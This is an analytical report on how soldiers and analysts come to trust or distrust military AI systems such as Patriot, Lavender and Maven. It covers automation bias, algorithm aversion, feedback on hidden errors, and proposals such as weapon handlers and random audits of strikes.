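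A reliability figure can also mislead soldiers when conditions change. In the example, 80 per cent of transponders replied, and a person who gave no reply had an 83 per cent chance of being an enemy. If the same soldier moves to an area with 10 enemies and 90 friends, and the transponders work as well as before, 18 friends will be silent along with the 10 enemies, so the chance falls to 36 per cent. A soldier who still relies on the 83 per cent figure will put far too much trust in silence as a sign of an enemy.

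People may also misuse what they learn about a system's errors. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot?* describes later Canadian research on software that detects targets automatically. The software helped people detect targets much better, whatever its bias, but those who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. This can be a mistake. For example, someone who knows that software tends to mistake civilians for soldiers should be more doubtful when it reports a soldier.

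### Explaining the system's reasoning

An explanation can help an operator judge a particular recommendation rather than the system's average performance. For example, if software shows that it labeled a vehicle a missile launcher because of a long tube on its roof, she can look for the tube. An explanation that only mentions a resemblance to earlier launchers gives her little to check.

Explanations made the Israeli personnel less averse to an algorithm's advice. But explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive, as Dzindolet and colleagues found when they told students why a detection aid might err. Perhaps an error seems less serious once people have been told why it might happen.

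The example below uses invented numbers to show how both effects can occur together. The operator again sees 90 right identifications and 10 wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right identifications rejected | 27 | 9 |
| Wrong identifications accepted | 4 | 7 |
| Total errors | 31 | 16 |

Explanations halve her total errors but nearly double the number of wrong identifications she accepts. They prevent 18 wrongful rejections but cause three more wrongful acceptances, so they do more harm than good if a wrongful acceptance is more than six times as bad as a wrongful rejection. A researcher who tested the explanations only on correct advice would have seen only the drop in wrongful rejections.

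Explanations may also matter less than performance. That is the main conclusion of research on how much of its reasoning a robot should display, covered in Space Daily's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*. An army that has to choose between fixing a fault and explaining it should usually fix it.

### Showing the system's confidence

A confidence level also applies to a single recommendation, so an operator can use it to decide which recommendations to check. Suppose software reports 98 per cent confidence in 60 identifications and 78 per cent in another 40, and both figures are accurate. On average, about one of the 60 and nine of the 40 will be wrong. An operator who has time to check only 40 can find nearly nine-tenths of the errors by checking the less certain group. Without informative confidence levels, she would find about four errors by checking 40.

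In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people an imperfect aid for a target-detection task. They presented the aid as an expert or a novice and set its confidence at 25, 50 or 75 per cent. People were more willing to comply with the aid when it was presented as an expert and was highly confident.

That willingness is useful only if the label and the confidence level are accurate. A manufacturer can call any software an expert, and the software may be overconfident. Confidence levels that were accurate in testing need checking again when the terrain or the enemy's equipment changes.

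### Training with deliberate failures

Operators may remember a system's failures better if they experience them than if they only read about them. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial plant using an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, though still not always enough. The study was small and involved no weapon.

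Deliberate failures can also make people think a system is worse than it is. In Guo and Yang's formula with equal weights, an enthusiast starts with a trust of 0.80. If instructors make the system fail in 5 of her 20 training runs, her trust falls to 0.77. If the system works 98 per cent of the time in service, she will need about 50 uses before her trust reaches 0.90, which would take 25 years with a weapon she fires twice a year.

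Failures staged in training can make trainees trust a system too little. Instructors can reduce this harm by telling trainees that the system fails far more often in training than in service. Random failures only teach a crew to trust the system less, so instructors can also stage failures where the system is actually weak. For example, a crew that sees a classifier fail on farm vehicles at dusk learns when to check it.

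Practising with a simulated version of a machine doesn't reliably build trust in the real one. The U.S. Marine Corps describes an experiment in which Marines trained a small ground robot to clear rooms in a virtual environment, to see whether this would help them trust the actual robot. Government Executive (2020) reports that what was evidently the same experiment was inconclusive.

Christianson and colleagues, two serving officers and a researcher, want training to cover operators' own behaviour as well as the machine's limits. They cite research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. Crews that know about this tendency may notice it in themselves. However, their evidence for such training comes largely from road safety, and drivers get far more practice than missile battery crews.

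They also recommend introducing AI in phases, beginning with training and less critical work. Their example is an Air Force wing that planned to start by using machine learning to reprogram aircraft software faster. People can check that work before anyone flies with it, so early mistakes should do less harm. Christianson was about to become the wing's vice commander, so he had inside knowledge but also a reason to favor its plan.

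### What the rules require

Governments have written rules that call for some of these remedies. They differ in legal force and in which systems they cover.

| Rule | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Training so that operators and commanders understand a weapon's autonomy and its limits | Binds the US military; Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as US policy in May 2026 |
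| Political Declaration on military AI | Training so that users understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias | Not legally binding; nearly 60 states had endorsed it by October 2024 |
| UN expert group's text on autonomous weapons | Measures against automation bias | Provisional in May 2025; the group is due to report to a treaty review conference in November 2026 |

The 2023 directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand and that clearly show the system's status. The displays on the Fort Carson vehicles, by contrast, may not have shown what had gone wrong.

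Under the Political Declaration, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, well enough for them to make informed judgements and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The May 2025 provisional text of the UN group working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons includes measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The text would bind a state only if it became part of a treaty that the state joined.

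Decision-support software may fall between these rules, because the directive and the UN text concern weapons, while the declaration concerns military AI more broadly. Kahn and colleagues write that US forces reportedly used one such system, Maven, extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Maven's users need to understand its errors as much as a missile crew needs to understand the errors of its own system. But if the software only recommends targets, the declaration probably applies to it more clearly than the directive does.

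The declaration's training clause and the UN passage also mention automation bias but not algorithm aversion. An army could eliminate automation bias by teaching its operators to reject every recommendation, which would make the system useless. The declaration partly guards against this by calling for users to understand a system's capabilities as well as its limits.

None of the three specifies how well an operator must understand the system. A course certificate is weak evidence of understanding, and so is a high understanding score on the Trust of Automated Systems Test, because operators rate themselves. A harder test would show operators recorded cases and ask them to predict, before seeing the answers, which ones the system got wrong.

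## Can operators learn a weapon's limits when its errors are hard to see?

An operator can predict which cases a system will get wrong only if she has had a chance to learn when its errors tend to occur. A course or a test report can cover faults that the developers already know about. She has to learn about the rest by using the system, but many weapons give her little evidence of their errors.

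### What learning from experience requires

Daniel Kahneman's school of psychology stressed the errors people make when they judge by intuition, while Gary Klein's rival school stressed the skill of experienced professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Collins, in *Expertise*, explains that learning them takes prolonged practice and quick, unequivocal feedback.

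An environment can be uncertain and still be learnable. Collins gives the example of poker. What a player can see only shifts the odds, but someone who plays enough hands learns by how much. Similarly, an operator can learn to work with a weapon that errs one time in ten if the errors tend to come with signs she can recognise.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they have learned. The two match closely in a "kind" environment but not in a "wicked" one.

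To learn a weapon's limits, an operator has to use it often and see how each use turned out. The weapon also has to stay the same, and she has to learn in conditions similar to those in which she will later depend on it.

### Few uses and hidden outcomes

Air defences can go years without firing in combat, and in the 2003 invasion of Iraq all the Patriot batteries together engaged only 11 targets. Suppose a system makes an error in 30 per cent of cases of one kind, and such cases make up 2 per cent of its work. An operator then needs about 500 uses to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering the error. An analyst who handles 100 identifications a day reaches 500 within a week, but a crew that engages 11 targets has only about a 6 per cent chance of encountering it.

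Crews see many more objects than they shoot at, and they can learn from those how well the system tracks. But they learn how well it classifies them only if somebody tells them what each object was.

Operators may have nobody to tell them that a strike on the ground was a mistake. If an air-defence battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, the loss is discovered because people are waiting for the aircraft to return. But a missile strike that destroys a house because software wrongly listed a resident as a fighter can look like a success from the air. An analyst who rejects the software's recommendation may never find out whether the man was a fighter unless someone keeps watching him.

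Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and its users learn of only 2 of the errors. Its apparent accuracy is then 98 per cent. By Guo and Yang's formula, even a user who gives each known failure three times the weight of a success would settle at a trust of about 0.94, which is too high for a system that is right 90 per cent of the time. In the laboratory, the extra weight that people gave to failures helped to keep their trust too low, but it can't make up for failures they never hear about.

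Hidden errors can also bias what an army learns. A unit will know if the software overlooks a fighter who then attacks it, but it may never know if the software wrongly marks a civilian as a target. An army that corrects only the errors it sees will therefore tend to make its software more likely to mark people as targets.

### Updates and enemies

An update can improve a system on average and still leave an experienced operator worse off. In a hypothetical example, the software assesses 100 farm vehicles and 100 buses, none of them military.

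| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Farm vehicles wrongly marked as launchers | 30 | 3 |
| Buses wrongly marked as launchers | 5 | 20 |
| Total errors | 35 | 23 |
| Errors left if the operator checks every farm vehicle but no buses | 5 | 20 |

The operator correctly learned from the old version to check farm vehicles. The new version makes a third fewer errors, but with the same habit she misses four times as many.

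Engineers can warn operators about some updates more easily than others. *Hands on the Trigger*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that older systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow rules that programmers wrote, so engineers can trace why an input produced an output. They can't do this reliably with machine learning, so developers who retrain a system may not know which kinds of error have changed until they test for them.

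New surroundings can do as much harm as new software. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs, with no sign of the problem. ARI is campaigning for legislation, but this weakness of machine learning is well known.

In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher and psychologist David Danks says that adversaries will try very hard to create situations that a weapon misperceives. He mentions a well-known trick in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign make many self-driving cars' perceptual systems mistake it for a speed-limit sign, without anyone touching the cars.

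Suppose a classifier is wrong about 60 per cent of vehicles under a certain kind of netting and 2 per cent of all others. In peacetime trials, 5 per cent of vehicles are under such netting, so the overall error rate is about 5 per cent. If the enemy discovers the weakness and covers half its vehicles with the netting, the rate rises to 31 per cent. An operator who has used the classifier thousands of times in peacetime will still expect about 5 per cent. She could correct this within a day or two if she saw which classifications were wrong, but perhaps not for months if she didn't.

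The system may not detect the change for her. Danks says researchers are good at building systems that work reliably in particular contexts, but that these systems are not necessarily good at recognising which context they are in.

### Roff and Danks's argument

Danks and Heather Roff argue in four steps that a record of reliable behaviour is the wrong basis for trusting a truly autonomous weapon. Their 2018 article, *"Trust but Verify": The Difficulty of Trusting Autonomous Weapons Systems*, shares its main title with Lushenko's.

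1. One kind of trust depends only on predictability and reliability. In an example that Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) take from the article, a driver trusts her car to start in the morning without knowing how it works inside. This kind of trust suits all manner of artefacts.
2. A weapon worthy of the name "autonomous" will not be predictable enough for this in the complex, changing conditions of war.
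3. Soldiers therefore need a deeper trust, like the trust between people, which comes from understanding the weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions.
4. The ways in which armed forces now buy weapons, train with them and deploy them prevent soldiers from developing such trust, so soldiers currently have no route to it.

The third step draws on how soldiers trust each other. In slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks note that training can't include every situation soldiers will meet. A soldier who knows why her comrade acts as he does can still work out what he will probably do in a new situation. Roff and Danks call trust based on knowing *what* something will do "thin" and trust based on knowing *why* "thick". They also conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for near-future weapons.

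Roff and Danks use "autonomous" more narrowly than usual, for weapons that also respond to shifts in context and make plans beyond the immediate goal. Patriot makes no such plans, even in automatic mode. According to the slides, the weapons Roff and Danks have in mind probably belong to the near future.

Roff and Danks's claim that soldiers have no route to trust is also better read as a claim about good reasons for trust than as a prediction. People trust machines on very little evidence. After only an introduction, Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot that was guessing. If Roff and Danks are right, soldiers may well trust an autonomous weapon without good reason.

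The slides suggest three remedies, and Roff and Danks think an army may need all of them:

- a specialist "handler" for each weapon, like the handler of a military dog
- training the weapon together with its whole unit, in boot camp or on missions where little is at stake
- a new process for developing and buying weapons, so that everyone involved understands them

A British training card, the Centre for Military Ethics' *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, lists their proposals differently: better training, transparent design and continuous evaluation. It connects these with JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 guidance on dependable AI, which requires continuous assessment throughout a system's life. Such assessment could reveal that an update has moved the errors from farm vehicles to buses, but it would help the operator only if somebody told her.

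### Do machines have values to understand?

Roff and Danks say in their slides that autonomous weapons don't have human beliefs, desires or reasons, and call them neither mere tools nor moral agents. They partly agree with the view that soldiers have nothing to understand about a weapon because it has no beliefs and cares about nothing.

In the interview, Danks says more plainly that the soldier needs to know what the system prioritises and which actions it can take. For example, if engineers have set a weapon to break off its attack whenever its confidence drops, a soldier who knows this can predict what it will do in a village where neither the soldier nor the weapon has operated before.

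Chhogyal and colleagues express the idea as a formula in which one agent's trust in another is a weighted sum of two parts, one based on the other's record and one based on what the first agent knows about it. They concentrate on the second part, which they calculate by counting the values the two share and subtracting those that conflict. Suppose a soldier cares about speed, concealment and sparing civilians, and the weapon is programmed to prioritize speed, concealment and destroying as many targets as possible. The last priority conflicts with sparing civilians, so the score is two shared values minus one conflict, or 1, which counts as positive trust.

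The score is too high because it gives the conflict over civilians no more weight than the agreement about speed. The model also requires explicitly programmed values. A system that learned from examples has no explicit list of values, and its developers may be wrong about what it learned to prioritise.

Others doubt that trust in a machine needs anything like values. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that people trust an AI when they hold certain expectations about its behaviour, without reference to intentions or morality. It adds that performance and reliability aren't enough, because military organisation, command and culture also have to change.

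The two kinds of trust may be more alike than Roff and Danks suggest. Knowing a weapon's priorities is useful because it helps a soldier predict what the weapon will do in new situations. Unless she reads the code, she can confirm those priorities only by watching what the weapon does. So thick trust needs feedback too, and a soldier who never learns how her strikes turned out will have as much trouble learning the weapon's priorities as learning its error rate.

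### Handlers and their gut feelings

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops the proposal for handlers. He denies that AI systems are agents, but thinks handlers should treat them as collaborators rather than tools. He thinks trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. People trust each other even though they can't see into each other's minds. A dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why the dog behaves as it does.

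Wood wants future handlers to be present while developers train the system, so that they can see the data and the mistakes and try to trick or "break" the system themselves. He also wants them to help the technicians find out what went wrong after a deployment. He expects this to give handlers more reliable gut feelings about when the system is likely to fail, which matter when there is no time to double-check.

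By Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, the training phase is the strongest part of the plan. People who design a test to trick a system know the right answer, so they see at once whether the system got it wrong, and they can run hundreds of these tests in a week. Intuitions that handlers form in the field deserve less confidence if nobody tells them which targets were wrong.

Familiarity also has limits, as Wood acknowledges. Owners who know their pets well don't always predict their behaviour, so he thinks a handler needs some technical knowledge too. Unlike a dog, an AI can fail because of bad data, programming errors or jamming, and one fault can spread through a whole network of weapons. New environments will always be difficult, but a handler who has watched the system fail in training will at least know that.

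Operators who get to know a machine well may also become attached to it. Wood repeats a story about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. He suggests having handlers bond with a particular AI program, which an army could load into one expendable machine after another. Handlers might then be less likely to risk their lives for a machine, but their fondness for the program could still lead them to overrate it.

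Wood calls his account a sketch and reports no test of it. The proposal may also be hard to apply on a large scale. An army can copy one trained program into thousands of drones, but thousands of operators can't all attend its training. Most would have to base their trust on what the few who attended told them.

### Restricting where the weapon operates

A military can also make a weapon more predictable by limiting its use. A weapon that nobody could trust in a city might be predictable enough to use against missiles over open sea for ten minutes. *Meaningful human command* (2023) treats trust in military AI as a contract that explicitly states the system's limits, so trusting the system means believing it will stay within them. If something goes wrong, investigators can compare what happened with what the contract allowed. The authors concede that a contract may not explain behaviour that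 nobody foresaw, and they leave open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy ethics and law.

Such limits answer much of Roff and Danks's argument because they undermine its second step. Conditions in war change constantly, but an army can choose to use a weapon only where they change little. Roff and Danks could reply that a weapon confined in this way isn't autonomous in their sense. That would save the argument, but it would then apply to few of the weapons armed forces use now. Wood makes the related legal point that a weapon whose effects soldiers can't control would be illegal to use anyway, so the most unpredictable weapons shouldn't reach the battlefield.

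How well limits work depends on whether somebody can tell when the weapon has crossed them. A crew can check a boundary on a map or a time on a clock. Rules such as "only where there are no civilians" or "only against vehicles like those in the tests" are much harder to check, and the enemy has every reason to make them harder still. Danks recommends that a person assess the system and its context before each mission and decide whether to send it. But a good decision depends on knowing which contexts are safe, and conditions may change after launch, when nobody can call the weapon back.

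McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, observes that people who talk about trusting an AI system accept some uncertainty about what it will do, whereas lawyers usually ask whether people can control it. Limits on a weapon's use are a form of control. They reduce how much an operator needs to know about the weapon, but they don't help her learn more about it.

### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

The feedback available to users of automated systems differed greatly across three recent wars. The claims about reliance below are inferred from how the systems work and how people reportedly used them, not from counts of how often users followed wrong output or rejected correct output.

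| | Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | Israel's Lavender | US Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Steers the drone to a target that the pilot has picked | Recommends people as suspected combatants | Helps to identify targets and passes information to commanders |
| What users can soon see | Hit or miss, if a camera is still transmitting | Whether the strike hit | Whether the strike hit |
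| What may stay hidden | The last seconds of the flight | Whether the person was a combatant | Whether the target was the right one |

The drone pilot gets the best feedback. She flies by video and picks a target, and the software then keeps the drone on course during the final approach, when jamming may cut the radio link. Because she chose the target, the drone isn't an autonomous weapon, and its software can fail only at a narrow task. If the software loses a vehicle among trees, the drone misses, and a second drone overhead can show her the miss within seconds. A crew that attacks several times a day could learn within weeks which targets the software tends to lose.

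An operator's video may cut out just when the automation takes over, so without a second camera she sees little of the part she most needs to judge. What she learns may also be out of date within months, because developers can change the software and the enemy can change its jamming or camouflage. And if she mistook a civilian's van for a military one, she won't discover the mistake from seeing the weapon hit it accurately.

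Ukraine also has decision-support software, including Delta and Kropyva. Kahn and colleagues say these systems combine battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations. Users may be far from the strike and see less of its effects.

### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024, *+972* magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the same report, the army had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 per cent correct. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts must examine each target independently.

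In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues also say the claim about seconds was probably wrong. Citing a 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders had decided to accept. They leave the controversy itself outside the scope of their study.

The two versions differ on who chiefly relied on the software. If reviewers had 20 seconds, they could hardly have checked whether a man belonged to an armed group, so in practice they relied on the software, whether they trusted it or were only following instructions. If commanders set the threshold, they made the main decision to rely on Lavender, and made it earlier and more deliberately. If the confidence figures are accurate, a commander who sets the threshold at 85 per cent instead of 95 triples the risk of error for a name that only just qualifies, from 5 to 15 per cent.

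Neither version gives the reviewers much chance to learn. They could see that a strike had hit, but seldom whether the dead man had been a fighter. The reported sample would be better evidence than the strikes, but it compared the software's answers with other intelligence, which could contain the same mistakes. If an informer wrongly named a man, both the software and the person checking it might have relied on the informer's claim.

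Researchers found algorithm aversion in experiments with Israeli personnel, which is a reason not to assume that Israeli reviewers deferred to the software out of trust. But the experiments involved no real strikes, so they don't establish what happened in Gaza.

A minimum time for human review does little to guarantee that errors will be caught. ARI wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Lavender's reviewers had 20 seconds, according to *+972*. Extra time helps reviewers who know which errors to look for, but Lavender's reviewers had little opportunity to learn this.

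### Maven in the war against Iran

Maven uses computer vision and other machine learning to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and it helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

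Analysts may use a targeting system many times before they get any feedback on its accuracy. Satellite images can show within hours that a building has collapsed, but finding out what was in it may take an investigation lasting months. By then, an analyst may have helped to select hundreds more targets in the same way.

Reports of errors have reached Washington faster than explanations of what caused them. ARI cites a letter of March 2026 in which US senators questioned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The accompanying press release includes questions about the bombing of a school and civilian casualties in Iran. ARI also says that the operations produced "documented targeting errors", but gives no source. A wrong strike during a campaign that used Maven could come from the software, old intelligence, a person's decision or a stray missile. Unless investigators identify the cause and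 tell Maven's users, those users can't learn from the error whether to trust the software less.

The system may not have stayed the same either. ARI, citing press reports, says that Maven included Claude, a commercial AI model made by Anthropic, which was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Companies replace such models often, and a dispute may force a sudden change of supplier. An analyst who had learned where one model went wrong would have to start over with its replacement, possibly during a war.

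These accounts do not establish how much commanders relied on Maven. The speed and number of the strikes suggest that nobody could have spent as long examining each target as before. But a commander who approves a target in minutes may have good independent evidence for it, and the thousands of strikes carried out do not show how many recommendations commanders rejected.

### Investigating a sample of strikes

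An army can create some of the missing feedback by choosing strikes at random and investigating them thoroughly. Suppose it has carried out 3,000 strikes, of which 5 per cent hit the wrong target. If investigators examine 200 of them and judge each one correctly, they will find about ten errors and can estimate the error rate at roughly 2 to 8 per cent. Analysts would then know that a system that appears to be 99 per cent accurate is less accurate than that.

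Ten errors are too few to show much of a pattern, so investigators would also need to look more closely at the kinds of target they suspect the system gets wrong, such as buildings that have recently changed use. They should report to the analysts who approved the strikes as well as to the developers, because the analysts have to decide what to check next time. They should also examine some of the recommendations that analysts rejected, or nobody will find out whether the rejections were mistakes.

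In wartime, investigators often can't reach the site of a strike, and witnesses may be dead or afraid. If investigators examine only the strikes they can reach, or those that drew complaints, the sample is not random. The errors it misses may be concentrated in places the enemy controls, where the software is also likely to have the poorest information.
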